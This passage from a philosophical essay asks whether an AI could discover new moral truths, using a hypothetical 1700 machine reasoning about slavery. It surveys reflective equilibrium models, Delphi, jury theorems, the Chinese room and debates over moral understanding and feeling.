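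Stenseke's results are a stronger objection to perfect moral machines than to moral discovery. They show that no machine can efficiently solve every problem of a certain kind, but a discovery requires only one new truth. No algorithm can decide every question in first-order logic either, and that didn't prevent the mathematical discoveries of 2026. People who try to follow these moral theories face the same limits, so the results don't show that humans have an advantage over machines.

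Stenseke also questions whether a machine that learns from data can produce any genuinely new moral insight, because its designers must make assumptions about which patterns to expect and decide what counts as success. Averaged over all possible patterns in the data, no learning method does better than any other, so a method works well only if its designers' assumptions are suitable. This is why, in the earlier example with eight kinds of act, seven correct labels did not determine the eighth.

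AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general claim that learning can't produce anything new. Its designers told it what counts as winning, yet it found new strategies. A planter who rewards a machine for fairness could likewise be surprised by its verdict on slavery. But the planter needs a moral reason for choosing fairness, whereas the rules of chess already define winning.

More computing power may also help less in ethics than in mathematics. The Germantown petitioners' argument about buying stolen people has depth 0, and the Quaker meetings that declined to act on it could surely follow it. The step from liberty of conscience to liberty of the body was harder, but it didn't need a long calculation either. Computing power would be more useful for moral questions that depend on many interacting facts, such as how to share a scarce vaccine among millions of people whose risks depend on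 who else receives it.

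## By what routes could a machine reach a new moral conclusion?

A machine could reach a new moral conclusion in at least four ways. It could combine new facts with principles that people already accept, remove inconsistencies from a set of moral views, look for a pattern in many judgements, or argue from first principles. The first produces only new applications of accepted principles. The other three could also produce new principles, but each can lead to a mistake that looks well supported.

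### New facts, old principles

Many people in 1700 would have agreed that it is wrong to torment a creature for no good reason. Some followers of Descartes also thought that animals were machines that felt nothing, so cutting open a live dog would torment nobody. Suppose the 1700 machine compares thousands of reports by shepherds, farriers and anatomists. It finds that injured animals guard their wounds, avoid whatever hurt them and grow calmer when given opium, just as people do. It concludes that animals probably suffer. Together with the old principle, this implies that cutting open a live dog for no good reason is wrong, even though some people who held the principle had thought it didn't apply to dogs.

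A program could search for such implications systematically. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros describe a "reasoning tool" that would store thousands of philosophical claims, apply rules of logic to them and report what follows, including connections that nobody had noticed.

New facts also change people's moral views. The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall thought that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) cites a 1976 study that supported him. The paper also suggests measuring how much a moral judgement depends on ignorance by giving people different amounts of information about the same case and comparing their answers. In 1700, for example, a researcher could have given some readers the log of a slave ship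 and others only the price list. A change of mind would not prove that the new view was right, since vivid but irrelevant details can also change minds. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore prefer the better-informed judgement only if the new information is relevant and the person sees it as relevant.

Applying a moral principle to new facts fails if either the facts or the principle is false. If the machine accepts that the winners of a just war may enslave their prisoners, then every new piece of evidence that a war was just will lead it to approve of more slavery. A principle can also be too vague to apply. Evidence that dogs suffer doesn't settle whether learning anatomy is a good enough reason to cut one open.

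### Making moral views consistent

Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to one another until they fit. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) reports that Nelson Goodman first proposed it to justify rules of inference, and that John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. Someone who uses it starts with some moral judgements and looks for principles that would account for them. If a judgement and a principle conflict, one of them has to change.

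This description is vague about which one should change. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, made it exact enough for a computer to follow. Their model has a fixed pool of sentences and a list of which sentences imply which. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts, and its *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the pool. If the pool contains N sentences, not counting their negations, the model scores the agent's views in three ways:

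- *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It is 1 − (m/N)², where m counts the mismatches. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as 1, and an implication that the agent has not accepted counts as 0.3.
- *Systematicity* measures how much the theory implies with how few principles. It is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves.
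- *Faithfulness* measures how much of the starting point survives. It is 1 − (d/N)², where d is the number of starting commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed.

The total score is a weighted average. Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. The computer repeatedly picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, until neither changes.

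This invented example has three judgements and two principles, so N is 5. The second column shows the judgements the 1700 machine starts with, and the other columns show the verdicts each principle implies.

| Case | Starting judgement | "Nobody may sell a person" | "Captors may sell anyone they hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsairs sell an English sailor in Algiers | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
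| An army sells a Christian prisoner of war | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| A trader sells an African captive in Barbados | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |

Neither principle fits all three judgements. The machine picks "Nobody may sell a person", which fits two of them, and reverses the third, now classing the sale in Barbados as wrong. No further changes are needed. Its one principle implies exactly what it accepts, so account and systematicity are both 1. Reversing one starting judgement lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96, so the total is 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.096 = 0.996.

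The alternatives score lower. Adopting the captors' principle would mean reversing two judgements and would score 0.984. Keeping all three judgements as separate principles would score 0.912, because three principles are less systematic than one. The machine therefore abandons its initial judgement that selling African captives is permissible and concludes that selling anyone is wrong.

The same procedure can also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the machine's texts had allowed armies to sell their prisoners. The captors' principle would then fit two of the three starting judgements and win with the same score of 0.996. The machine would conclude that the corsairs did nothing wrong in selling the sailor. Its views would be as consistent as before, but further from the truth.

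The problem is even worse when there is no inconsistency to repair. A third principle in the pool, "Christians may not be sold, but other people may", would fit all three original judgements, so the machine would get a perfect score of 1 without revising its judgement about Barbados. Coherent error of this kind is the main weakness of reflective equilibrium. A further case might expose the error, since the principle would no longer fit if the archive also permitted the sale of a baptized African. But a planter could then replace religion with descent and make everything fit again.

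Defenders of the method reply that it requires more than coherence, as Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*. A common suggestion is that the starting commitments must have some credibility of their own. This would rule out starting from arbitrary claims, but it would not have helped much in 1700, when many educated people found the claim that slavery was permissible about as credible as any of their other moral beliefs.

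The results also depend on the weights. If faithfulness had more weight than account, the best-scoring state in the original example would keep the judgement that the sale in Barbados was permissible, even if the machine's own principle forbade it. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, vary them by topic or let the user choose them.

They also ran the model from 500 random starting points, and 95 per cent of the runs reached the best possible score. This is encouraging for the method as a way to make views coherent, but the score does not measure truth. In one of their examples, two rival principles fit the starting judgements equally well, and the program ends up with one or the other by chance. A machine that reached a true moral principle this way would have done so more or less by luck.

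The model of reflective equilibrium can't invent principles, because it can only test those in its pool from the start. A language model could add new ones to the pool. Reflective equilibrium could then lead to a principle that nobody had held before, but the language model would have invented it.

### Learning a pattern from judgements

A machine can also start with judgements alone and learn to predict them. Guarini did this on a small scale with a neural network called the Moral Case Classifier. Its input was short descriptions of how Jack or Jill killed someone or allowed someone to die, with a motive and a consequence, and it learned to classify them as permissible or impermissible. It was trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. As a by-product, it learned to place similar cases near each other, although its training did not specify which cases were alike.

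Guarini was interested in cases like Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist, in which someone kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. The network learned that allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden is permissible, but that killing for the same reason is not. Guarini argues that on one measure of similarity, the killing case is nevertheless closer to the permissible cases. This might prompt someone to reconsider the verdict on killing. Similarly, the 1700 machine's internal map of cases could place enslavement very close to kidnapping, although its texts treat only kidnapping as a crime. But Guarini points out that there are many measures of similarity and it isn't obvious which to use. Closeness on the map may suggest that two cases deserve the same verdict, but someone still needs to find a reason why they do.

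Some programs write out the pattern they find as a principle. *GENETH* describes one that infers a principle consistent with all its training cases and applies it provisionally to new ones. Users can trace each clause of the principle back to the cases that led to it, which makes mistakes easier to find. The principle could be new even if all the judgements used to infer it were familiar.

The best-known attempt to learn morality from judgements is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It handled small changes of wording well, answering that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched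 crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.

Delphi also gave some strange answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful but $15 million okay. Part of the problem was the data, which *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out included judgements that are not moral, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. Most of the crowdworkers were also educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a system like Delphi can pick up any prejudices its crowdworkers share.

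If a Delphi built in 1700 had condemned a slave sale that its crowdworkers permitted, the test would have counted this as an error. A system like Delphi could therefore make a moral discovery only by giving an answer that its test marks wrong. Jiang and colleagues never intended it to discover moral truths, and they favour combining what it learns with principles of justice that can overrule popular prejudice. Somebody would have to supply those principles, which raises the same difficulties as reflective equilibrium.

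Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a machine to correct people's judgements as well as learn them. Their example is deciding which of two patients should get a donated kidney.

1. Researchers ask people which features of patients should and should not matter. In preliminary surveys, most people said that urgency and time on the waiting list should matter and that race, religion and wealth should not. They disagreed about criminal records and about how many dependants a patient has.
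2. Participants choose between patients in cases where these features conflict, and a program learns how each participant weighs them.
3. The program predicts what each participant would choose if they were better informed, less confused and free of bias.

A surgeon who has to allocate a kidney at three in the morning could then compare their hurried decision with the machine's prediction of what they would decide under better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say their goal is not an AI that tells people "what is really and truly moral or immoral", but they do think the corrected judgements are evidence of what is really moral.

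This method could produce a verdict that no participant has ever given, but it removes only the biases that people recognize as biases. Suppose someone had used it in 1700 to ask planters what should determine whether one person may own another. Many might have agreed that their own debts should not matter, and the program could have removed the influence of debt from their judgements. But they would probably have said that descent should matter, so the program would have kept its influence.

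### When many judges are better than one

People who hope to find moral truth in large numbers of judgements can appeal to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote. The usual version assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that voters make their errors independently.

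With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With 101 judges, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of

(101 choose k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ,

where "101 choose k" is the number of ways to pick which k judges are right. The sum is the figure of about 98 per cent given earlier for 101 raters. For judges who are each right only 40 per cent of the time, it is the probability that the majority is *wrong*.

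Independence is just as important. Suppose the judges all had the same upbringing, which makes each of them right 70 per cent of the time on three quarters of moral questions but only 30 per cent of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time on average. However, a majority of 101 of them is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time, and adding a million more judges would not improve that.

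Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that such theorems also assume there is a correct answer, so they cannot show that moral truths exist. They accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but reject the conclusion that very large groups are infallible, which they think results from unjustified assumptions. They also see a tension between independence and competence, which the example above illustrates. The judges' errors are independent only within each group of questions, and in one group they do worse than a coin flip.

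Humans may need an outside perspective to correct some of their moral errors. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consulting more people can't correct errors that all humans share. Artificial agents might help because they would see things differently, but Gudmunsen thinks they would need a nature of their own, and suggests evolving them instead of designing them in the usual way. A machine trained on human texts has little of this independence. Agreement among a hundred copies of the 1700 machine would add little, because they would share an archive and therefore many of its errors.

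### Patterns across cultures

A machine might avoid the errors of any one society by using judgements from many. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* builds on this idea, proposing that future systems could progress from recognizing patterns in moral judgements to inferring rules, and then to finding "meta-patterns" that many systems of rules share. A meta-pattern must be coherent, appear in different cultures, remain stable over time and give consistent answers in new situations. To distinguish it from a statistical accident, the paper adds further tests, such as whether the pattern carries over from medical to business ethics and survives difficult counterexamples.

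The proposal is speculative. It describes no working system that has found such a pattern, and its extension from formal subjects such as mathematics to ethics is admittedly hypothetical. The criteria are also too easy to meet. Before 1700, slavery existed in many cultures, lasted for thousands of years and had elaborate laws that judges could apply to new cases, so the 1700 machine could reasonably report "some people may own others" as a moral meta-pattern. Testing this principle against counterexamples, such as a captive whom nobody had any right to seize, assumes some of the moral knowledge that the machine is supposed to find, because a slaveholder would not have accepted that this was a counterexample.

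Another proposed test is whether a pattern predicts how moral views will change. If the 1700 machine had predicted the abolition of slavery, that would have been impressive, but it would still have been a prediction about what people would come to think, and people's moral views can also get worse.

### Arguing from first principles

Philosophers often argue from a general principle, and a machine could do the same. Suppose the 1700 machine starts from the principle that one may not treat two people differently unless there is a relevant difference between them. It then goes through the differences that slaveholders cite. If a master says that his greater intelligence entitles him to own others, he has to accept that anyone more intelligent than he is may own him. The same goes for strength. Abraham Lincoln wrote down an argument of this kind in the 1850s, about 150 years after the machine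 would have reached it.

A slaveholder could respond that the relevant difference is being a Christian. If all that matters is whether someone is a Christian at all, the argument about intelligence doesn't work here, because nobody could claim a right to own the slaveholder by being more Christian than he is. The machine would need a further argument that religion is not a relevant difference, which it may find but can't derive from the general principle alone.

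New principles are most likely to come from this kind of reasoning, because the machine can construct them instead of choosing from a list. It might do so by taking a type of argument or position from one field and trying it in another. According to the abstract of a talk at the AAP Conference (2026), philosophers often make progress this way, and language models might be able to learn to do it because they are good at recognizing patterns. The Germantown petitioners did something similar when they argued from liberty of conscience to liberty of the body.

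It is hard to train a machine to reason well about morality because there is no answer key. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and developers would use the grades to improve them. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. The plan assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognize than to write. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, for example, though few could have written his books. If this is also true of machines, each generation could recognize reasoning that is somewhat better than its own.

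Graders are supposed to assess how well a system argues, not whether they agree with it. Scholars in 1700 had studied Aristotle, who believed that some people are slaves by nature, but if they graded only the reasoning, a machine could still get a high grade for a good argument against slavery. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must have gone badly wrong, such as that the Earth is flat. This exception is sensible, but some graders in 1700 might have thought the same about the conclusion that all slavery is wrong. The first generation of machines would then have learned to avoid that conclusion and graded the second generation accordingly.

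Even with fair graders, getting better at philosophy may not lead a machine to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do, would be equally good philosophers. If so, each generation would argue better than the last without getting closer to settling which theory is right. Better reasoning might also make a machine's views more coherent without correcting the mistakes it started with.

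The blogger has two replies. The first is that a sufficiently competent philosopher may be able to see that a certain moral theory is true, just as a sufficiently competent biologist can see that evolution is true. This comparison is not very convincing, because biologists had fossils and living species to study and did not have to rely on one another's assessments. The second is that people already know some philosophical truths that don't follow from consistency alone, such as that the universe was not created five minutes ago and made to look old. Whatever gives people this knowledge might work for machines too. That is a reasonable hope, but someone who doubts that moral knowledge exists will not accept that ethics is a similar case.

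Partly because of these doubts, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AIs could find the right answers at only about 60 per cent. That estimate covers any method and has no date. The blogger is more confident that AIs would at least get closer to the right answers than humans do. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests another plan, choosing among machines by how well they reason about questions that people can check.

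One could also build several ladders and trust the conclusions they agree on. Their agreement would be better evidence if the ladders started from different texts and different graders. Suppose one machine learned only from Chinese texts written before 1700, another only from Arabic texts and a third only from European ones. If all three concluded that slavery was wrong, it would be hard to attribute this to prejudice in their texts, since all three societies practised slavery. If all three concluded that slavery was acceptable, they would agree just as much, but the obvious explanation would be that they had learned this view from their texts.

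## Does moral knowledge require understanding or feeling?

Suppose the 1700 machine has concluded that slavery is always wrong, however it got there, and has a correct account of why. If premise 5 of the argument for machine moral discovery is true, the machine knows that slavery is wrong, whether or not it understands anything. Critics object that machines don't understand what their words mean or why a moral truth holds, that they feel nothing, and that they have no life in which moral reasons could matter to them.

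These objections differ in how much they would rule out if they succeeded. A parrot that repeats a sailor's confession to a murder knows nothing about the murder, but a magistrate who overhears it could learn that a murder took place. If the machine is like the parrot, premise 5 is false because there is no knower, yet people could still learn something new from the machine. An objection could go further and deny that the machine holds knowledge even in the way a textbook does. It could also deny that a machine would ever produce a new moral truth, in which case there would be none for people to learn from it.

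### Do machines know what they are saying?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. People outside pass in questions. He looks up the shapes and copies out the answers so well that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does only what this man does, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Gudmunsen quotes Searle as writing that a computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

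A common reply is that the man is only part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer succeeds. Searle was arguing against the idea that the right program is enough for thought, not against the possibility of a thinking machine. He considered people to be machines of a kind, and he allowed that an artefact that duplicated the causes of human thought might duplicate thought too.

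Even if Searle is right that the man in the Chinese room does not understand what he writes, the people outside can read it. If they ask why slavery is wrong and the answer is correct, they may learn why from it. The Chinese room is therefore an argument against the machine having moral knowledge, but not against people making moral discoveries through its output.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols come to mean anything to the system that uses them. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese goes from one unfamiliar symbol to the next without learning what any of them means. Children avoid this problem because they encounter horses as well as the word "horse".

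Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models get round this problem without solving it. The models rely on connections between words and the world that the people who wrote the training texts had already made. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. The person who reads the model's output supplies the meaning. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models give people access to knowledge but are not knowers, which fits Floridi's earlier verdict on artificial agents.

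They distinguish three ways in which people ground their words: by perceiving and handling things, by receiving reliable information about them, and by exchanging reasons with people who hold one another accountable for what they say. People can ground "snow" in the first way by seeing and touching it, but wrongness has no colour or temperature. If "wrong" gets its meaning mainly from the exchange of reasons, then a machine's lack of eyes and hands matters less for understanding "wrong" than for understanding "snow", and whether it can take part in that exchange matters more.

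Other researchers think that language models have some grounding of their own. Mollo and Millière, whom Floridi and colleagues discuss, suggest that training on human feedback may tie a model's internal states to things in the world. Wu and colleagues found that a matching scene or caption made the right word easier for models to predict than word statistics alone would explain. When they disabled some of the components that carry this evidence through the network, the models did worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that a picture is another human-made representation, so the model has linked representations to each other and not to the world.

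That reply is hard to limit to machines, because the human eye also sends the brain signals rather than snow. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have experience as well as representations, but they concede that philosophers still dispute whether a machine with good enough senses and movement could ground its symbols. Second-hand grounding also seems to be enough for a lot of human knowledge, such as what historians know about Caesar.

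### When a new truth counts as a hallucination

The same paper has a test for when a model's answer is sound. Let h be a person's situation, including the question they ask. P_human(h) is the set of claims that a suitably idealized person could draw from reliable texts in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that people read in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

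meaning that everything in it is also in the human set. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, the human set is light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not, and Floridi and colleagues call the extra claim a hallucination.

A hallucination in this sense can be true. In one of their examples, a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna gave correct advice about writing Python code. They count this as a failure because nothing in the company's customer service material supported the advice.

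The test allows for moral discovery, because the human set contains whatever an *idealized* person could conclude, whether or not anyone has concluded it. If an ideal reader of the 1700 machine's archive could work out that slavery is always wrong, the machine's answer is sound, and it may still be new to everyone alive. The test does exclude truths that even an ideal reader could not get from the texts. It also depends on which texts are reliable, and the formula can't determine that.

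The framework has a further difficulty with moral principles. It treats a claim as the set of possible worlds in which the claim is true. If "slavery is always wrong" is necessarily true, it is true in every world, as is "2 + 2 = 4", so the framework counts them as the same claim. If a machine's texts support one correct sum, they therefore also support its claim that slavery is always wrong, and that claim can't count as a hallucination. This is Dretske's problem with necessary truths again, and because of it the test can't yet separate a well-supported moral principle from one the machine got right by luck.

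Floridi and colleagues also describe a case in which a model's output counts as knowledge. The human route and the model's route must lead to the same single possible world, and the questioner's own experience must already rule out every world except the actual one, so the questioner has nothing left to find out. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there may be more interesting cases. It still confirms that, on this theory, an output can be knowledge even though the system that produced it knows nothing.

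### Success without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that machines can do so well without understanding anything because people have separated acting successfully from being intelligent. He begins with the old idea, which he credits to Borges, that the dictionary already contains every text and only the arrangement of the words makes the difference. In this sense, the dictionary in 1700 contained both "slavery is always wrong" and "slavery is sometimes permissible". A language model adds a very good way of arranging words, and Floridi thinks it can do this without understanding any of them.

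*Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems as solving problems and shaping outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, doubts Floridi's slogan that "we have liberated agency from intelligence", objecting that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. People rated its answers during training, so some of the intelligence behind its success may be theirs.

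Either way, agency without intelligence is more of a problem for premise 5 than for discovery. If any machines have the kind of agency Floridi describes, the ones that produced new mathematics in 2026 do, and mathematicians learned from their results without first settling whether the machines understood algebra. If success in mathematics doesn't require understanding, someone who thinks success in ethics does has to explain the difference.

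### Knowing that it is wrong and seeing why

One possible difference is that in ethics people care whether someone sees *why* an act is wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that knowing why an act is wrong differs from understanding why. In one of her examples, Mary has thought hard about eating meat and tells Eleanor that it is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, because she can't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers treat well.

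Hills lists six abilities that someone needs in order to understand why a moral claim is true. The table adds invented tests of these abilities. In the tests, the claim is that buying a certain captive in Pennsylvania is wrong, and the reason is that kidnappers stole him. The similar case is an English sailor whom corsairs have seized from his ship.

| Ability | A test for the 1700 machine |
|---|---|
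| Follow someone else's explanation | Read the Germantown petition and identify the step that a buyer of captives would have to reject |
| Explain it in one's own words | Make the argument to a reader who has never heard of the petition |
| Get from the reason to the conclusion | From the fact that kidnappers took the man, conclude that buying him is wrong |
| Do the same in a similar case | From the fact that corsairs seized the sailor, conclude that buying him is wrong |
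| Get from the conclusion to the right reason | Pick out the kidnapping, and not the man's age or price, as what makes the purchase wrong |
| Do the same in a similar case | Pick out the seizure, and not the sailor's religion, as what makes that purchase wrong |

All six abilities are things a system does, so it should be possible to test for them without knowing what goes on inside it. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of them requires consciousness. Hills thinks each ability is necessary for moral understanding, and suspects that together they are sufficient if the claim and the reason are both correct.

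Semler suggests a moral version of the Chinese room, in which the man in the room responds to moral reasons but has no moral understanding. Suppose his rule book is good enough to pass all six tests, even for cases its writers hadn't thought of. If the six abilities are sufficient for understanding, then the man or the room understands why slavery is wrong. Someone who finds that absurd has to say what is missing, and "real understanding" isn't an answer. The missing element would also have to be something that Mary has and Eleanor lacks.

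One serious limit of the tests is that they require the right explanation, so the examiner must already know it. An examiner in 1700 who thought the sailor's religion was what made his sale wrong would have failed the machine on the last test.

### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, rejects Hills's distinction. On this view, Eleanor is in the same state as Mary but knows less. Understanding why something is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong. How much is enough depends on the context, just as a drawer can be empty by household standards but not by the standards of a vacuum chamber. Riaz also argues that moral understanding is a kind of knowledge.

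Sliwa measures how much someone knows by the possibilities they can tell apart and rule out, which is close to information theory. Farming could be cruel because of crowded stalls, lack of movement, bad food, the separation of mothers from their young, or the journey to slaughter. If each of these is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. "Farming is cruel" rules out only the one in which all five are absent. If the possibilities are equally likely, Eleanor, who knows only that farming is cruel, has log₂(32/31), or about 0.05 bits, of information. Mary, who knows exactly which of the five are present, has 5 bits. Sliwa doesn't make this calculation, and it overstates Eleanor's knowledge because she can't even conceive of some of these possibilities.

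Stephen Grimm objects that a student could accept every step of a proof on a teacher's word and still not see how the theorem follows. Accepting more sentences doesn't seem to help. Sliwa replies that accepting a sentence is not the same as learning what it means. When a doctor tells two people that a friend died of small cell carcinoma, the one with medical training learns more, because she can rule out cancers the layman has never heard of.

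If understanding is a matter of knowing enough, it requires nothing that a machine must lack, and a system that could tell all 32 possibilities apart would have a good claim to understand what is wrong with farming. But Sliwa also takes knowledge to be a mental state to which the knower has some first-personal access. A critic who doubts that machines have mental states will therefore deny that they have either moral understanding or moral knowledge, which returns to Searle's objection.

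Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether understanding can depend on luck. Hills imagines a school that receives a set of history books, all wildly inaccurate except one. A pupil who happens to get the accurate copy reads that Stalin had millions of people killed and concludes that he was evil. Hills says that the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know that he was, since any other copy would have misled him. Sliwa replies that someone who looks at an apple-shaped box with a real apple hidden inside uses their eyes to form a true belief that an apple is there, but doesn't see an apple. If Hills is right, a machine that happened to find the one accurate account in an otherwise inaccurate archive could understand why slavery is wrong without knowing that it is. The usual worry is the reverse, that machines could have knowledge without understanding it.

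Sliwa also gives the example of Julie, who is kind and honest and always notices what matters. If someone asks her why she acted as she did, she shrugs and says that it was the right thing to do. Sliwa thinks that Julie understands right and wrong very well and just can't put it into words. Language models, by contrast, can always put something into words. If articulate explanation isn't necessary for moral understanding, it may not be very good evidence of it either.

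People can also lack the words for a wrong. Sliwa points out that before the term "stalking" came into common use in the early 1990s, a victim could know well that someone was wronging her and still be unable to convey it fully. A machine that learned only from texts would then have found little about this wrong. In 1700, such a machine might likewise have missed much of what enslaved people knew.

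Even if machines lack understanding in Hills's sense, their account of why slavery is wrong can be correct, and a reader who has the six abilities can follow it, explain it to others and apply it to the next case. So this objection again shows at most that the machine itself lacks moral knowledge. It would rule out discovery only if a system without understanding could never arrive at the right reasons, and neither Hills nor Sliwa argues for that.

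### Must one have felt pain to know that it is bad?

George Orwell watched an execution in Burma. On the way to the gallows the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell wrote that he had not realized until then what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Sliwa uses this to show that people can come to understand a wrong by witnessing it, without reasoning. She holds that even the most detailed description can't match the experience.

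Sentimentalists believe that moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy and guilt, while rationalists think that reason alone can establish moral principles. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* argues that the sentimentalist account of moral understanding has significant advantages over the rationalist one. If understanding a wrong requires feeling something about it, a machine without feelings could not understand why an act is wrong.

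Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a moral zombie that behaves exactly as people do but feels nothing. It gives to charity, insults its enemies and apologizes. Véliz argues that it isn't a moral agent, because understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt some. People who think about hurting someone remember what pain is like and flinch. For a system that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

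Véliz requires only a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of the same pain another person feels. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathize with a woman in labour.

Semler replies that there is more than one way to have the concept of pain. A being that had never felt pain could still know that creatures in pain want it to stop, that pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. People rely on this kind of knowledge all the time. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand that making one suffer is wrong. And someone who has felt ordinary sadness should not assume that she therefore understands depression.

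A defender of Véliz can say that everyone in these examples has felt *something*, and that this small amount of experience makes their moral understanding possible. Semler admits that moral understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative, because there are no known examples, but also asks why so little experience should matter so much. If a person can't learn what depression is like from her own sadness, it isn't clear how she could learn what it is like to be a slave from stubbing her toe.

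Experience of pain is clearly not enough on its own for moral knowledge. Every slaveholding planter had felt pain and could have imagined what a whipping was like without reading about it. Many still lacked the willingness to treat other people's pain as equal in importance to their own. It is an open question whether that willingness is a feeling or a judgement.

A machine also doesn't seem to need to feel pain to make some discoveries about it. The 1700 machine needed only written reports to infer that dogs suffer, and it could also take the principle that suffering is bad from its texts. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that systems trained on human data will probably pick up human intuitions, and that current models already describe pointless intense pain as bad.

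This reply is partly right, but it makes the machine dependent on its informants. If the archive contains a claim that some people hardly feel the lash, a reader who has felt one can at least be suspicious, while the machine can only compare the claim with other sentences. Lack of feeling would therefore do the most harm where testimony is sparse or dishonest, as it was about slavery, and people have also overlooked moral truths in such cases. This version of the objection comes closest to ruling out moral discovery by a machine, but it doesn't show that such discovery is impossible. Even a dishonest archive may contain advertisements for runaways and records of revolts, which are hard to explain if the captives hardly suffered.

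Véliz also doubts that instructions can ever replace feeling. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but there would always be another case nobody had thought of. This is a fair criticism of systems that follow lists of rules, but it is less clear that it applies to language models, which learn from examples of how people talk about vaccination and suffering and don't need a separate instruction for each case.

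Véliz argues that intelligence is not enough, citing psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. Semler answers that psychopaths may understand morality but not care about it. They also have trouble controlling their behaviour in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether their lack of feeling explains their moral failures. A machine without feelings might not have those other problems.

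### Would a competent machine refute sentimentalism?

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar asks whether a system that was good at moral reasoning but felt nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He also suggests that if the system's moral judgements turned out to depend on circuits that do the job of emotions, that might instead support sentimentalism.

The answer depends on what the sentimentalist claims. One claim is that feelings make things right or wrong, so that cruelty is wrong because of how people feel about it. A competent machine is compatible with this claim, since it could learn which acts people feel strongly about, just as a blind person can learn which colours people find calming. The other claim is that no one can judge something right or wrong without feeling. A competent machine seems to be a counterexample to this, but the sentimentalist can reply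 that it borrows the results of other people's feelings, much as Floridi thinks it borrows the meanings of their words.

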